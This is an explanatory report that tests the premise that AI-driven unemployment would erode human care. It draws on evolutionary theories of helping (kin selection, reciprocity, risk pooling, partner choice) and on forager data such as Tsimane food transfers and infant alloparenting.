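# Does human care for others depend on their productivity? Evidence from evolution and prehistory

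## What is the claim, and what evidence could test it?

Human beings keep alive many people who cannot feed themselves. Parents support children for years, households look after frail grandparents, neighbours bring meals to the sick, and taxpayers in richer countries fund pensions and disability benefits. Biologists, anthropologists and archaeologists have long studied how this behaviour arose and whom it reached in hunter-gatherer societies. Their findings bear on a newer worry, that machines could come to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people can. Some expect that human solidarity, a community's or a society's shared readiness to support its members, would then collapse because most people would be economically unnecessary. This report calls that claim the premise. The premise is a forecast, but it depends on a belief that evidence can test, that people have looked after each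 other in the past because they needed each other's work. Care here means food, protection, nursing, transport and any other help that someone gives to a person who needs it, whatever the motive.

The premise is conditional, and its condition is not met as of late 2026, because the great majority of people who want paid work still have it. Studies conflict on whether AI has begun to reduce employment among young workers.

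### Three claims in one

The premise combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. People might stop caring for those they know. Communities might stop sharing with members who produce nothing. States and firms might stop providing things like wages, schools and pensions.

People express the claim about private care more as a fear than as an argument. The investment analyst Lyn Alden came close to it in a February 2025 social media post, when she asked how humans will treat other humans if they don't need them for anything. She wrote that our empathetic instincts evolved "in a world where we needed each other", and that the most and least capable fifths of a tribe did not differ hugely. She then imagines technology making the bottom fifth economically irrelevant, then the next fifth, and so on up. But Alden does not claim that anyone would abandon a parent or a friend.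 She describes something that people "intuit more than they say aloud", and she thinks robots will take longer to replace humans than most people expect. She ends the post by discussing the minority who own the machines and what they might do with everybody else.

Her remark about the tribe is partly a factual claim. Healthy adults in a foraging band may well have differed only modestly in what they brought home, but every band also had infants and, from time to time, someone with a smashed leg or failing eyes. The gap in output between these people and the best hunter was as wide as possible, at least for a while.

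The economist Daniel Susskind, author of *A World Without Work*, makes a careful and fairly mild version of the claim about sharing. He told Andy Fitch, who interviewed him for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, that solidarity today rests partly on a shared effort, in which "everyone who can is trying to pull their economic weight". Susskind calls the loss of this the contribution problem. A universal basic income, paid to everyone without conditions, would share out the money but not solve this problem. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster's complaint that it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labour of others. But "everyone who can" exempts people who can't, and "trying" is about effort, so a person could produce nothing and still meet this standard. Susskind also thinks solidarity can be rebuilt by attaching conditions to the income, so that recipients do things their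 community values.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a much darker scenario, in which elites no longer depend on the labour of other classes, cut ties with them and withdraw into isolated palace households. Institutions that rest on empathy, national identity and mutual dependence break down. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, a worst case to guard against. The scenario bears on both the claim about sharing and the claim about provision, but people inside the palaces could still look after one another.

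Most of the published argument is about provision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and firms serve ordinary people largely because they need them, and would have less reason to do so if machines did the work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shares the concern as it applies to democracy in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." These writers differ in how sure they are of the outcome. Duvenaud grants that keeping humans alive may turn out to be very cheap, and says he has no conclusive account of how they would end up with nothing. Amodei thinks rich companies may be able to keep paying employees long after those employees stop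 adding economic value. Drago and Laine deny that the bad path is inevitable, and point to Norway, which had a strong democracy before the oil money arrived.

Their argument is about states and firms, and none of them claims that parents would stop feeding their children or that friends would desert the sick. Drago and Laine imagine a junior employee called Mike, who is nice to be around but whose firm has strong reasons to replace him with a cheaper machine, and they observe that companies routinely dismiss people their leaders like. Provision by states and firms could therefore fail even if people cared for each other as much as ever, and evidence of devoted nursing, however plentiful, would not refute the argument.

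The claims do overlap at one point. Drago and Laine say that people without economic power would, at best, have to rely on "benevolent charity" from those who hold it. Whether they would receive such charity, and for how long, depends partly on what motivates people to help those who are of no use to them.

### Four meanings of "productive"

The word "productive" causes a lot of confusion. In its narrowest sense, it refers to a person's current output. Researchers who study foragers usually measure this in food calories, which lets them sort people into net producers, who bring in more than they eat, and net consumers, who eat more than they bring in. A toddler is a net consumer by a wide margin, and so is an excellent hunter who is too feverish to hunt.

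A sick hunter and a child may both produce plenty later, but being valued for expected output is different from being valued for current output. A group that fed only those who produced something that day would lose its hunters to their first serious infection and have no next generation.

People also do useful work other than getting food. Someone who cannot hunt may mind small children, mend tools, settle quarrels, or remember where there was water in the last bad drought. Calorie counts leave out this work, much as wages leave out unpaid work in a modern economy. Susskind told Fitch that about 15 million people in Britain volunteer regularly, half as many as do paid work. Their volunteering is worth an estimated £50 billion a year, though the market pays them little or nothing for it.

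Bargaining power is the meaning that matters most in the argument about states and firms. It is the ability to make others take notice by withholding something they want or threatening trouble. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley companies that do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave. People who produce more often have more bargaining power, but it is easy to have one without the other. A slave may produce a great deal and still be unable to demand anything. Politicians compete for the support of retired voters, even though these voters produce little.

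Automation would not affect all four equally. It could eliminate the market value of someone's current and future output without affecting the help a grandmother gives by watching the children after school, unless machines take over that too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive machine alternatives even in companionship.

The looseness of the word also makes the premise hard to test. If a band fed a man who could not hunt, a defender can reply that he probably made good tools. If he had lost the use of his hands, perhaps he told stories. Each reply may be correct in the particular case. But if any conceivable usefulness will do, no evidence could count against the premise. It would also predict nothing about automation, because a person whom machines have put out of work can still tell stories. The meaning therefore has to be fixed before anyone looks at the cases.

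### Four hypotheses about whom care reaches

If care follows current output, people get help in proportion to what they are producing, and lose it when they stop. Care might instead follow expected return, which is what a helper or the helper's relatives can expect to gain later from the person helped. It might follow relatedness and interdependence, so that people help their kin and anyone whose survival their own welfare depends on. Or it might follow need, and go to whoever is worst off and within reach. These hypotheses make different predictions about who gets help.

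| If care follows... | A child | An injured hunter | An old person past work | A person disabled for life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current output | Little until the child can forage | Stops when he stops hunting | Stops | Little or none |
| Expected return | Yes, if the child is likely to survive | Yes, if he is likely to recover | Only in exchange for knowledge, childminding or other help still to come | Little, unless other useful work is possible |
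| Relatedness and interdependence | Yes, mainly from kin | Yes, from kin and from those who rely on him | Yes, from children and close companions | Yes, from kin and close companions; little from others |
| Need | Yes | Yes, for as long as he is laid up | Yes, and more as frailty grows | Yes, for life, from whoever is able to help |

Care for infants rules out the strict form of the first hypothesis, because infants are fed without producing anything, but it doesn't help separate the other three. Care for an injured hunter is not a much better test, because broken bones mend and his companions may expect him to bring them meat again. The informative cases are old people who can no longer do even light work and people with permanent disabilities. Help should dwindle in these cases if it depends on expected return, but continue if it depends on need. To distinguish need from relatedness, we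 must also know who helped and how they treated people in the same condition who had no family.

How a group treats a disabled man when food runs short, or when the camp must move and he cannot walk, shows much more about what its help depends on than how it treats him when there is meat to spare. In times of plenty, almost any motive would be enough for his companions to feed him.

These hypotheses can each be partly true. Need might determine whether people help at all, while kinship determines how much they give and for how long. But the premise holds only if the first or second hypothesis explains most care. If care mainly follows relatedness and interdependence, mass unemployment would leave families and friendships largely as they are, and would endanger people whose survival depends on strangers. If care mainly follows need, the premise is wrong about private care and probably about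 sharing too. In either case, the question of states and firms would stay open, because governments respond to different pressures than families do.

### Why people help, and why helping evolved

Alden passes quickly over the distinction between a motive and its evolutionary cause, which biologists treat as basic. A motive is what moves a person to act, and its evolutionary cause is the reason it spread through a population over many generations. For example, humans like sweet food, and the usual explanation is that a taste for sugar led their ancestors to ripe fruit and so to energy. But people eat cake because they like the taste, and they also like sweeteners that contain no energy.

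A mother's attachment to her baby presumably spread because attached mothers had more surviving offspring, but she makes no such calculation, and adoptive parents can feel the same attachment to a child with none of their genes. Biologists have proposed several evolutionary causes for motives to help others, including kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they share genes with the helper, and reciprocity, which is helping where help is likely to be returned. Even a habit of giving purely by need could have a self-interested origin. Under risk pooling, whoever has a surplus helps whoever is in need, and nobody keeps track of debts. People who shared in this way may have survived more bad years than others.

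Empathy may have evolved among people who needed one another, but it does not follow that it would disappear when the need does. Selection could have produced empathy for any suffering companion, useful or not, because that response was beneficial enough on average. It could also have produced a more selective empathy that depends on whether the sufferer seems lazy, is a stranger, or is unlikely ever to return the favour. If empathy depends on signs of usefulness, automation might remove those signs, which would considerably strengthen the premise, but it would not remove other possible triggers such as a familiar face or a cry of pain. Evolutionary theory is consistent with both kinds of empathy, so only evidence about actual behaviour can distinguish them. The motives themselves are unlikely to change much over the decades covered by AI forecasts, because natural selection works over many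 generations.

None of this settles what anyone ought to do. Evidence that prehistoric bands regularly left disabled members behind would not excuse doing the same now, nor would a record of unfailing kindness by itself create a duty to care for others. Humans also evolved a capacity for cruelty, and few people think that makes cruelty right. The past can show which human dispositions an institution may be able to rely on and which it would have to compensate for.

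### The span of time

This history spans nearly three million years, and people have farmed for only about the last 0.4% of it. The dates are approximate, and new fossils sometimes change them.

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.8 million | Age of the oldest fossil usually assigned to our genus, *Homo*, a partial jaw from Ethiopia |
| 2 million | *Homo erectus* appears |
| 1.8 million | Early members of *Homo* live at Dmanisi, in Georgia |
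| 430,000 | Early Neanderthals live in northern Spain |
| 300,000 | Age of the oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco |
| 40,000 | Neanderthals disappear |
| 11,500 | Farming begins in south-western Asia |

Farming is a useful dividing line because it changed how hard it was to care for someone. A settled household with a full grain store can fairly easily support a person who cannot walk. Foragers who move camp every few weeks and store little food have to carry that person, delay the move, or leave them behind. Long-term care among mobile foragers is therefore stronger evidence against the premise that care depends on productivity than the same care in a farming village.

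Older evidence is also scarcer. For most of the period, there are only bones, stone tools and the places where they were found. A healed fracture can show that somebody lived for years after an injury, but not who brought the food or how they felt about it. Anthropologists who live with foragers can watch who feeds whom and ask why, so their records are far richer. These foragers are modern, though, and many trade with farmers or deal with governments. Their behavior shows what people do when they live by foraging, but it is indirect evidence of what *Homo erectus* did.

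## How could care for someone who gives nothing back evolve?

Caring for someone takes food and time and is sometimes dangerous. A tendency to do it could spread by natural selection only if people who had it left, on average, more copies of their genes than people who looked after only themselves. Biologists have proposed several ways this could happen, including kin selection and reciprocity. Each depends on a condition, and most of these conditions are hard to meet when the person in need, such as a hunter paralysed by a fall, will never repay the help.

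### Relatives

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out the condition for kin selection. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative can spread even if the bearer loses by it, because the relative may carry a copy too. Biologists call the condition Hamilton's rule and write it as

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the reproductive success the helper loses and *b* is the reproductive success the recipient gains, which can be thought of as numbers of children. Relatedness, *r*, is the chance that the recipient carries a copy, through common descent, of a given gene in the helper. It is one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for first cousins.

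If nursing a feverish brother leaves the nurse with 0.2 fewer children on average, and lets the brother have one child he would otherwise not have had, then *r* × *b* is 0.5. This is more than 0.2, so selection favours the nursing. For a first cousin, *r* × *b* is only 0.125, so selection works against the nursing unless the cousin gains more than 1.6 children. Hamilton concluded that in a world where genes alone determined behaviour, nobody would die for one other person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins.

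Hamilton's rule can still favor helping a relative in need. Hamilton showed that a transfer in which the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses cannot evolve even between siblings, because relatedness is less than one. The help has to be worth more to the recipient than to the giver, and it often is. For example, a meal that makes little difference to a well-fed hunter may keep his starving brother alive.

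But *b* measures reproduction, and survival counts only so far as it leads to reproduction. Suppose the brother has broken his back, will have no more children and cannot help his relatives raise theirs. Feeding him for twenty years may keep him alive that long, but *b* is still about zero. Multiplying it by a relatedness of one half leaves it at about zero, so the rule does not favour feeding him if doing so reduces the helper's own reproduction at all. The same is true for an identical twin, whose relatedness is one.

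Few real cases are this bleak. Many people with severe impairments have children or look after their nephews and nieces, and in the early weeks of an illness or injury nobody can be sure who will recover. A one-in-ten chance that a brother will recover and have two more children is worth 0.1 to his sibling under the rule (0.5 × 0.1 × 2), enough to justify a modest effort. The carer's age matters too. In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton expected an animal that has finished reproducing to be entirely altruistic, because it has no further offspring to lose. By that reasoning, an elderly mother would lose almost nothing genetically by nursing a disabled son. But she could spend the same hours on her grandchildren, and under the rule even a small benefit to them would outweigh anything she did for him.

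Kin selection therefore explains well why people feed healthy children, whose reproductive lives are ahead of them, and why food flows from older to younger relatives among people such as the Tsimane of Bolivia. On its own, it does not predict lifelong care for a dependent adult. If families provide such care anyway, they must be responding to the person as a relative, regardless of their reproductive prospects.

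### Reciprocity and the banker's paradox

The American biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1971 that help can also evolve between unrelated animals if the recipient is likely enough to return the favour. The condition is similar to Hamilton's, but the chance of a return replaces relatedness. If a hunter loses 2 units by giving away some meat and gains 6 by getting meat back on a hungry day, giving benefits the hunter on average as long as the chance of a return is above one in three.

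Some birds behave in roughly this way. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues on flycatchers, small birds that attack owls near their nests and sometimes help their neighbours do the same. The researchers let 32 pairs choose between helping neighbours that had earlier helped them and neighbours that had not. Thirty pairs attacked the owl near their former helpers, two stayed at their own nests, and none helped the neighbours that had not helped them.

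A paralysed hunter has almost no chance of returning a favour in kind, however grateful he is. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) distinguish people who fail to return a favour because they are cheating from those who are unable to return it. The experiments they review suggest that people are good at spotting cheats, and that the mental mechanism involved does not respond to innocent mistakes from which nobody profits. Perhaps, then, people would not resent a disabled man for failing to return their help, but helping him would still bring them little in return.

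Banks have limited money and prefer to lend it to customers who will pay it back, so people complain that they lend only to those who don't need a loan. Tooby and Cosmides argue that our ancestors faced the same problem. A forager needed help most when illness or injury had made her least likely to return it, and whoever helped her had less time and food for companions more likely to return the help. Helping is still worthwhile when it takes little effort and ends the danger. Someone who holds out a branch to a drowning man loses almost nothing and gets back a healthy companion. Nursing a person through months of dangerous illness takes a lot of time and food, and it may fail. If the patient dies or becomes permanently disabled, the helper gets nothing back, and Tooby and Cosmides say that selection might then be expected to produce "hardhearted abandonment".

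Tooby and Cosmides begin their answer with how hard a person is to replace. Suppose a woman has two companions. One brings her a lot of meat, but several other people would do the same if he died. The other brings her less, but he is the only person in the area who can set bones. If both fall ill, she has more reason to save the bonesetter, although the hunter gives her more. People whom others found hard to replace would have survived more crises, so selection should have made us want to be hard to replace. Tooby and Cosmides see signs of this desire in people's wish to be valued as individuals, their habit of cultivating skills that others lack, and their jealousy towards newcomers with the same talents.

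The other part of their answer concerns friends who have a lasting stake in one's welfare. Such a stake can grow from very little. If I matter to you, you have a reason to keep me alive. That makes you valuable to me, so I have a reason to keep you alive, which makes me matter more to you. Their example is a childless aunt who can pass on her genes only through her nephew. She would sacrifice everything for him, so he has good reason to take a risk to save her, though he owes her nothing. In good times, such a friend may be hard to tell from a fair-weather friend. Tooby and Cosmides think this is why people remember for life who helped them when they were in trouble.

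This account of friendship seems plausible, but the support for it is mostly everyday observation, and in 1996 the two knew of no experiments on the traits they predicted. It also only partly explains care for the paralysed hunter. If he is the one who remembers where water lay in the last drought, he is still hard to replace, but not if a stroke has also taken his speech. On this theory, friends evolved to have a stake in each other because it preserved people who were willing and able to keep supplying benefits, and he is no longer able. The theory therefore still depends on expected return, though return includes far more than calories.

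The bonesetter example is more relevant than the paradox to the premise that care depends on productivity. The hunter produced more than the bonesetter but was in greater danger of abandonment because he was easier to replace. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, a machine that did a man's job would threaten his friendships much less than one that made him easy to replace as a friend.

### Pooling risk

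Under risk pooling, nobody needs to judge whether a particular person is a good investment. Suppose two households each fail to get enough food one year in ten, and their bad years are independent. Alone, each goes hungry ten years in a hundred. Now suppose each household feeds the other whenever the other fails, and one good harvest or hunting season is enough for both. They go hungry only when both fail, which is one year in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). In about 18 other years, exactly one household fails (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18) and the other supports it.

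The gain from pooling depends on households failing independently. In a drought, everybody fails at once and there is nothing to share. If the two households' failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 5.5 years out of a hundred, and if the correlation is perfect, pooling achieves nothing. This is one reason to have partners who live some distance away, as Maasai herders do in their need-based system of livestock gifts.

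The same arithmetic that favours sharing food in a bad year can also favour feeding someone with a lasting disability, as long as people adopt the rule before they know whom it will benefit. Suppose one of ten young hunters will suffer a disabling injury. Feeding him afterwards takes one ration a day, so the other nine each give up a ninth of a ration. Before the injury, each hunter has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a full ration and a nine-in-ten chance of giving up a ninth of one, so he can expect to give 0.1 of a ration a day and receive 0.1. But a ration is worth far more to a man who would otherwise starve than a ninth of a ration is to each man who gives it up. All ten therefore have better prospects with the rule than without it, even though one of them will never give anything back. Fire insurance works the same way for its buyers, most of whom never have a fire.

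This is a good argument that prudent people would agree to such cover, but a weaker one that it would evolve. Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and saving an injured man who has no more children doesn't directly add any. The cover would have to do so indirectly. He may already have children who do better with a living father, or the assurance of help may make everyone bolder. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people who could count on rescue were able to take up productive but dangerous work such as hunting large game, and a band that ate more as a result could easily have fed one or two dependants.

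After one hunter is injured, the other nine could save food by going back on the arrangement. But while they still hunt, any of them may be injured next, and if the band abandons its first injured member, the others can expect the same treatment. This reason to keep the arrangement is weaker when someone is disabled from birth, because the hunters never shared that risk. Parents did, since none of them knew which child would be affected.

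### Stakes, partners and reputations

Interdependence requires only that the helper is better off while the recipient is alive, even if the recipient never returns the help. A good pathfinder or a man who speaks the neighbours' language benefits the whole camp just by doing what they would do anyway. A husband and wife both have a stake in their children even if they no longer like each other. Hamilton's rule still applies if *r* is replaced by the helper's stake, which is the share of the recipient's gain or loss that the helper also experiences.

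People have little direct stake in the survival of someone who can do nothing, but they may have an indirect stake through somebody else. If the best tracker in the band refuses to leave his paralysed brother, everyone who eats the tracker's meat has a reason to help carry the brother. Interdependence can therefore spread the work of care well beyond the family, but it does not explain why the tracker cares about his brother.

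Partner choice may better explain care for the helpless. Tooby and Cosmides picture each person as having room for only a few friends and trying to choose them well. People want to know how a possible friend will behave when they are of no use to him. His generosity to the camp's best hunter reveals little, since he may just be currying favour. If he has spent a winter feeding a man who will never hunt again, he is probably not keeping close track of what he gets back, and he would probably do the same for his next friend. On this account, the care impresses others because the person receiving it gives nothing in return. Selection favours such care if others can see it, if it is hard to fake, and if those who see it are free to choose their companions. It favours only as much care as it takes to impress them, which might be a good deal in a camp of thirty people where everyone knows who is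 nursing whom.

People who help others can gain a reputation that leads third parties to help them in return. Alexander (1987), in *Biology of Moral Systems*, called this indirect reciprocity. The condition has the same form as before, except that the chance of knowing another person's reputation replaces the chance of a direct return. In the modelling paper *Dynamic utility*, direct and indirect reciprocity of the same strength have exactly the same effect on the payoffs of cooperation.

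A paralysed man benefits from this in two ways. The reputation he earned before he was paralysed may still bring him help, and the people who feed him improve their own. A person disabled from birth has had no chance to earn credit by hunting, and so depends wholly on what carers gain from being seen to help. Carers gain only if others approve, so concern for reputation would increase care for the helpless in a band that admired it and discourage it in one that thought it a waste of meat. In *Hidden Depths*, the archaeologist Penny Spikins (2022) argues that sensitivity to what others think of us is a main driver of our willingness to act for the common good. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether others will approve of caring for the helpless.

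### Care as disease control

A carer who sits up with a feverish child may catch the infection and spread it to their own household, but most of these theories treat illness as bad luck that affects only one person. In *Why Care* (2020), the anthropologist Sharon Kessler asks how care for the sick could have evolved despite the risk of contagion. Her answer involves the whole network of people around the patient.

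Kessler separates social care, which helps a sick individual recover, from community health behaviour, which keeps disease from spreading. Many animals do one or the other. Dwarf mongooses have fed an injured group member, while ants and termites remove or bury their dead. Kessler proposes that the two merged in the human line and that each then favoured the evolution of the other. Nursing the sick exposes carers to infection, which increases the value of habits such as disposing of waste and burying corpses. Those habits make nursing less dangerous, so more of it can evolve, which makes the habits more valuable still. It also helps that carers tend to be people already in close contact with the patient. Kessler cites an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of caregiving today happens within family networks.

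In this theory, people with injuries and disabilities made it easier for care of the sick to evolve, whether or not they ever hunted again. Our ancestors often could not tell infectious conditions from non-infectious ones. If they helped in both cases, the non-infectious ones lowered the average burden on carers. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a carer loses 5 units by nursing an infectious patient and 1 by nursing an injured one, and that the two are equally common. The average loss is then 3 units. A disposition to care that brought 4 units of benefit per case would spread, but it would die out if every patient were infectious.

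This explains a readiness to nurse the sick better than it explains feeding someone for decades. A broken back is not contagious, and people would know that after the first month. Kessler's survey also offers little evidence that other species care for their permanently disabled. *Megaponera analis*, an African ant that raids termite nests, carries injured nest-mates home and licks their wounds. Of the treated ants, 80 per cent recover, compared with 10 per cent of those left untreated. Ants that have lost one or two legs are treated and later return to raiding, but those that have lost five are left behind because they cannot get into the right position to be carried. The rescuers do not seem to assess whether an injured ant will be useful again. In one population of Japanese macaques, many animals are born with malformed limbs, and researchers found that the others gave them no special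 care.

### A motive broader than its causes

None of these routes directly explains lifelong care for someone who will never give anything back, although risk pooling and partner choice come fairly close. Many evolutionary writers therefore attribute such care to a general motive to help any companion in distress, which spread because it usually benefited the helper and still operates when it doesn't. Cosmides and Tooby (2006), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, describe our moral intuitions similarly, as rules that evolved in bands of a few dozen people and that we still apply in response to the same cues in nations of millions.

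The motive to care for someone who gives nothing back most likely evolved from attachment to infants. Kessler notes that caring for the sick involves feeding and carrying them, as parents do with their young. She also draws on work that traces responses to any distressed companion back to the brain systems for offspring care. One wild chimpanzee mother carried her infant's body for more than two months after it died of a respiratory illness, while it swelled and then mummified. Expected return cannot account for this behavior, and a leading explanation is that it is a by-product of the maternal bond.

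Selection would leave the motive so broad partly because being choosy leads to mistakes. Suppose that of every 100 injured companions, 80 will recover if somebody feeds them and 20 will not recover even if fed. Feeding each one takes 2 units from the helper, and each recovery brings the helper 10. Someone who feeds all 100 gains 800 units and uses 200, for a net gain of 600. A choosier helper turns away the 20 hopeless cases but also wrongly turns away 8 of the others. He feeds 72 people at a net gain of 8 each, for a total of 576. He would have to make fewer than 5 such mistakes to do better than the helper who feeds everyone.

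With long-term care, the choosy helper does better. If each of the 20 hopeless cases uses up 10 units over the years, helping everyone yields only 440, while he still gets 576. He also makes fewer mistakes over time, because a prognosis that was doubtful in the first week is clear by the second year. Indiscriminate care does better again only if hopeless cases are rare. With 2 in 100 instead of 20, it yields 764, against about 704 for a helper who wrongly gives up on a tenth of the rest. The argument from overshoot is therefore strong for the first weeks of nursing, but for the twentieth year it depends on how often our ancestors faced hopeless cases.

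Hamilton gave reason to expect sharper discrimination, because a helper who can tell close relatives from other neighbours, and who saves his help for them, does better than one who can't. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after their own hatch, but drive them off by the end of the first week, when chicks have begun to wander between nests. Noddies, a kind of tern, nest in trees, where chicks cannot wander, and never learn to recognise their own. Animals apparently come to discriminate where indiscriminate care would waste a lot of effort. However, Hamilton listed one anomaly for his theory: emperor penguins that have lost a chick are very eager to foster others.

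Evidence about human motives partly fits a broad disposition to help. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014), participants judged how winners of Carnegie Hero Medals had decided to risk their lives to save others, based on interviews with the rescuers. They rated the accounts as overwhelmingly intuitive. The rescuers evidently did not stop to work out a return, but a rescue lasts minutes, and a quick reaction can still respond to signs of a person's value. *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism* (Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama, 1994) asked people whom they would help in hypothetical situations. For everyday favours, they chose the sick over the healthy, the poor over the wealthy, and the very young or very old over those in between. When the stakes were higher, they gave more weight to kinship and preferred a woman who could still have children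 to one past menopause. These choices suggest that people do small favours for whoever needs them, but that more demanding help, which would include feeding a dependent adult for decades, follows something closer to Hamilton's rule.

The psychologist Howard Rachlin (2002) doubts that any inherited mechanism is necessary. He argues that a lifelong pattern of kindness benefits a person even though a single kind act may not, and that people can keep to the pattern only if they refuse to decide case by case. Someone who had learned this would go on feeding a paralysed friend because he no longer asked whether it was worth it. Rachlin's account and the evolutionary one predict much the same behaviour in adults, so we cannot tell which is correct from evidence of devoted care alone.

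A more serious complaint about overshoot is that it can explain any outcome. If a band nurses a helpless man for twenty years, its motive to care can be said to have overshot, but if the band abandons him, one can just as easily say that selection made the motive more discriminating. *The Evolutionary Psychology of Human Pro-sociality*, by Barclay and van Vugt, treats mistakes and by-products as explanations to be compared with others, such as kinship and reciprocity, and offers a way to diagnose which applies. This is the right approach, because a claim that some behaviour is a by-product ought to lead to predictions that differ from those of the other explanations.

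Testing this idea requires saying in advance which cues trigger the motive to care. If the cues are helplessness, distress and familiarity, people should care as much for a companion who will never recover as for one who looks equally ill but will be hunting again by spring. They should also keep caring after they learn the prognosis. If they help less once they learn that recovery is unlikely, they were counting on a return. Kessler proposes a comparison across species, in which researchers would report every case where an animal could have received care and did not, as well as the cases of care that get published. They would then check whether species that care for sick adults also raise their young in particular ways. The macaque evidence suggests that attentive mothering is not enough to produce such care, since Japanese macaque mothers are attentive to their own infants. If care for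 disabled adults appeared mainly in species where several adults feed each infant, that would support the idea that it grew out of shared child-rearing, since the comparison could easily have gone against it.

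## Who supports children before they can support themselves?

Humans start life consuming more than they produce, and continue to do so for an unusually long time. Young chimpanzees nurse for about five years, then find nearly all their own food. Foragers usually wean their children between the ages of two and four, but the children need other people's food for another decade or more. Among the Tsimane, who fish, hunt and grow plantains and rice in the Bolivian Amazon, people on average eat more than they produce for most of their first 20 years, according to *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers* (Hooper, Gurven and colleagues, 2015).

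Children can supply much of their own food long before they can fully support themselves. Kramer and Veile report in *Infant allocare in traditional societies* that Hadza children in Tanzania supply about half their own calories by the age of five in some seasons, and that children in a Maya farming village in Mexico produce half of what they eat by six. Others must supply the rest, and the household often also has a baby who produces no food.

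Human mothers also give birth more often than chimpanzees do. The average gap between births among hunter-gatherers is about three and a half years, according to *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (Chaudhary, Page and colleagues, 2024). If every child survives and needs feeding for 18 years, a mother has about five dependent children by the time the eldest is nearly grown. A chimpanzee mother, with five years or more between births, rarely has more than one dependent child at a time. The useful questions are who feeds these children and what makes those people give more or less.

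### Food in Tsimane families

Hooper and colleagues studied 1,254 people in eight Tsimane communities for an average of 14 months. About twice a week, they asked each family what its members had produced over the previous two days, who had eaten it and who had received some of it raw. They then calculated the net flow between people, or what one person gave another minus what came back.

| Giver and receiver | Average net flow (calories a day) | Largest net flow |
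|---|---|---|
| Father to all his children | 1,107 | 1,737, in his thirties |
| Mother to all her children | 177 | 1,042, in her thirties |
| Grandfather to all his grandchildren | 223 | 337, in his sixties |
| Grandmother to all her grandchildren | 117 | 176, in her forties |
| Parents to a daughter, until her late twenties | 437 | 701, at about age ten |
| Parents to a son, until about 15 | 393 | 792, at about age ten |

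These figures leave out breast milk and the work of preparing food, so they understate what mothers contribute. The mothers' average is also low because, in their late sixties and seventies, mothers receive about 474 calories a day more from their grown children than they give them. They still give their grandchildren about 50 calories a day.

Grandparents give a grandchild under 12 about 164 calories a day even when both parents live in the community. They give about 90 more if the mother is absent and about 60 more if the father is absent. These increases are a response to need, but they are far smaller than what parents themselves give.

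If Hamilton's rule explains lasting support, a family in need should receive food from close relatives but not from unrelated neighbours. Hooper and colleagues tested this on 3,279 pairs of families, each with an older and a younger family from the same community. They measured a family's need as the calories it consumed minus those it produced.

Need affected food sharing more between parents and their grown children's families than between unrelated families. The younger family's need had an effect of 0.42 on what it received from parents, compared with 0.04 between unrelated families. An effect of 1 would mean that a family one standard deviation needier than average received one standard deviation more food. The giving family's surplus had a larger effect, at 0.96 between parents and children and 0.05 between non-kin. When the researchers used an indirect estimate of need, the effect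 of a grown child's need fell to 0.13, which could be due to chance, but the effect of the parents' surplus was still 0.64. So parents' giving seems to depend more reliably on their own surplus than on their children's need.

Older families usually gave food to younger ones because they had more productive adults and fewer small children. In the minority of closely related pairs where the older family had more mouths to feed, the model predicts that food would go the other way. Kinship largely determined which families supported each other over the long run, and need, rather than age, then determined which of them received food.

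On average, the older family in an unrelated pair gave the younger one about 49 calories a day, roughly half a banana. These small amounts could add up, since a family has many more unrelated neighbours than parents, but the estimate is imprecise and the amount given hardly varied with need.

The study measured lasting net transfers, so it would miss a great deal of everyday sharing. Suppose one family gives its neighbours 5,000 calories of fish on Monday and receives 5,000 calories of meat from them on Friday. Both families eat better that week, but the net transfer is zero. Such sharing can be extensive. *Hunter-Gatherer Social Networks and Reproductive Success* reports that households among the Mbendjele BaYaka, foragers in the Congo rainforest, give an average of 36.8 per cent of what they produce to people outside the household. The Tsimane results therefore show that people who are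 not kin seldom support a family through years of shortage, not that neighbours are selfish. The lack of lasting support matters more for the premise, because a person whom machines had made permanently unproductive would need such support and could not repay it in food.

### Who looks after the babies?

Children need someone to hold, wash and watch them as well as feed them. Biologists call anyone other than a parent who helps with this an alloparent. Ape mothers raise their young with little help, but they give birth far apart, and each infant becomes independent before the next arrives. Human children grow slowly and need a lot of food and care, and the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that mothers could not have raised them in quick succession without alloparents.

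Hrdy also argued that a baby with several possible carers does better if it can tell who is willing to help and can win them over. Halcrow, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *Care of Infants in the Past*, summarise her view that selection favoured infants who were good at reading other people's intentions. If this is right, shared childcare helped produce the sensitivity to other minds that much adult sympathy depends on.

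Studies that time childcare show that mothers have help. Kramer and Veile compared the care of nursing infants among the Maya and among the Savanna Pumé, hunter-gatherers in Venezuela. Mothers gave 57 per cent of direct care, such as nursing, holding and washing, and other people, including fathers, gave 43 per cent. Pumé infants had an average of nine carers besides their mothers. The figures Kramer and Veile collected from earlier studies vary widely.

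| People | What researchers measured | Share from people other than the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Efe, Central Africa | Care at 18 weeks | 60% |
| Aka, Central Africa | Holding in camp at 1 to 4 months | About 50% |
| Savanna Pumé, Venezuela | Direct care of nursing infants | 49% |
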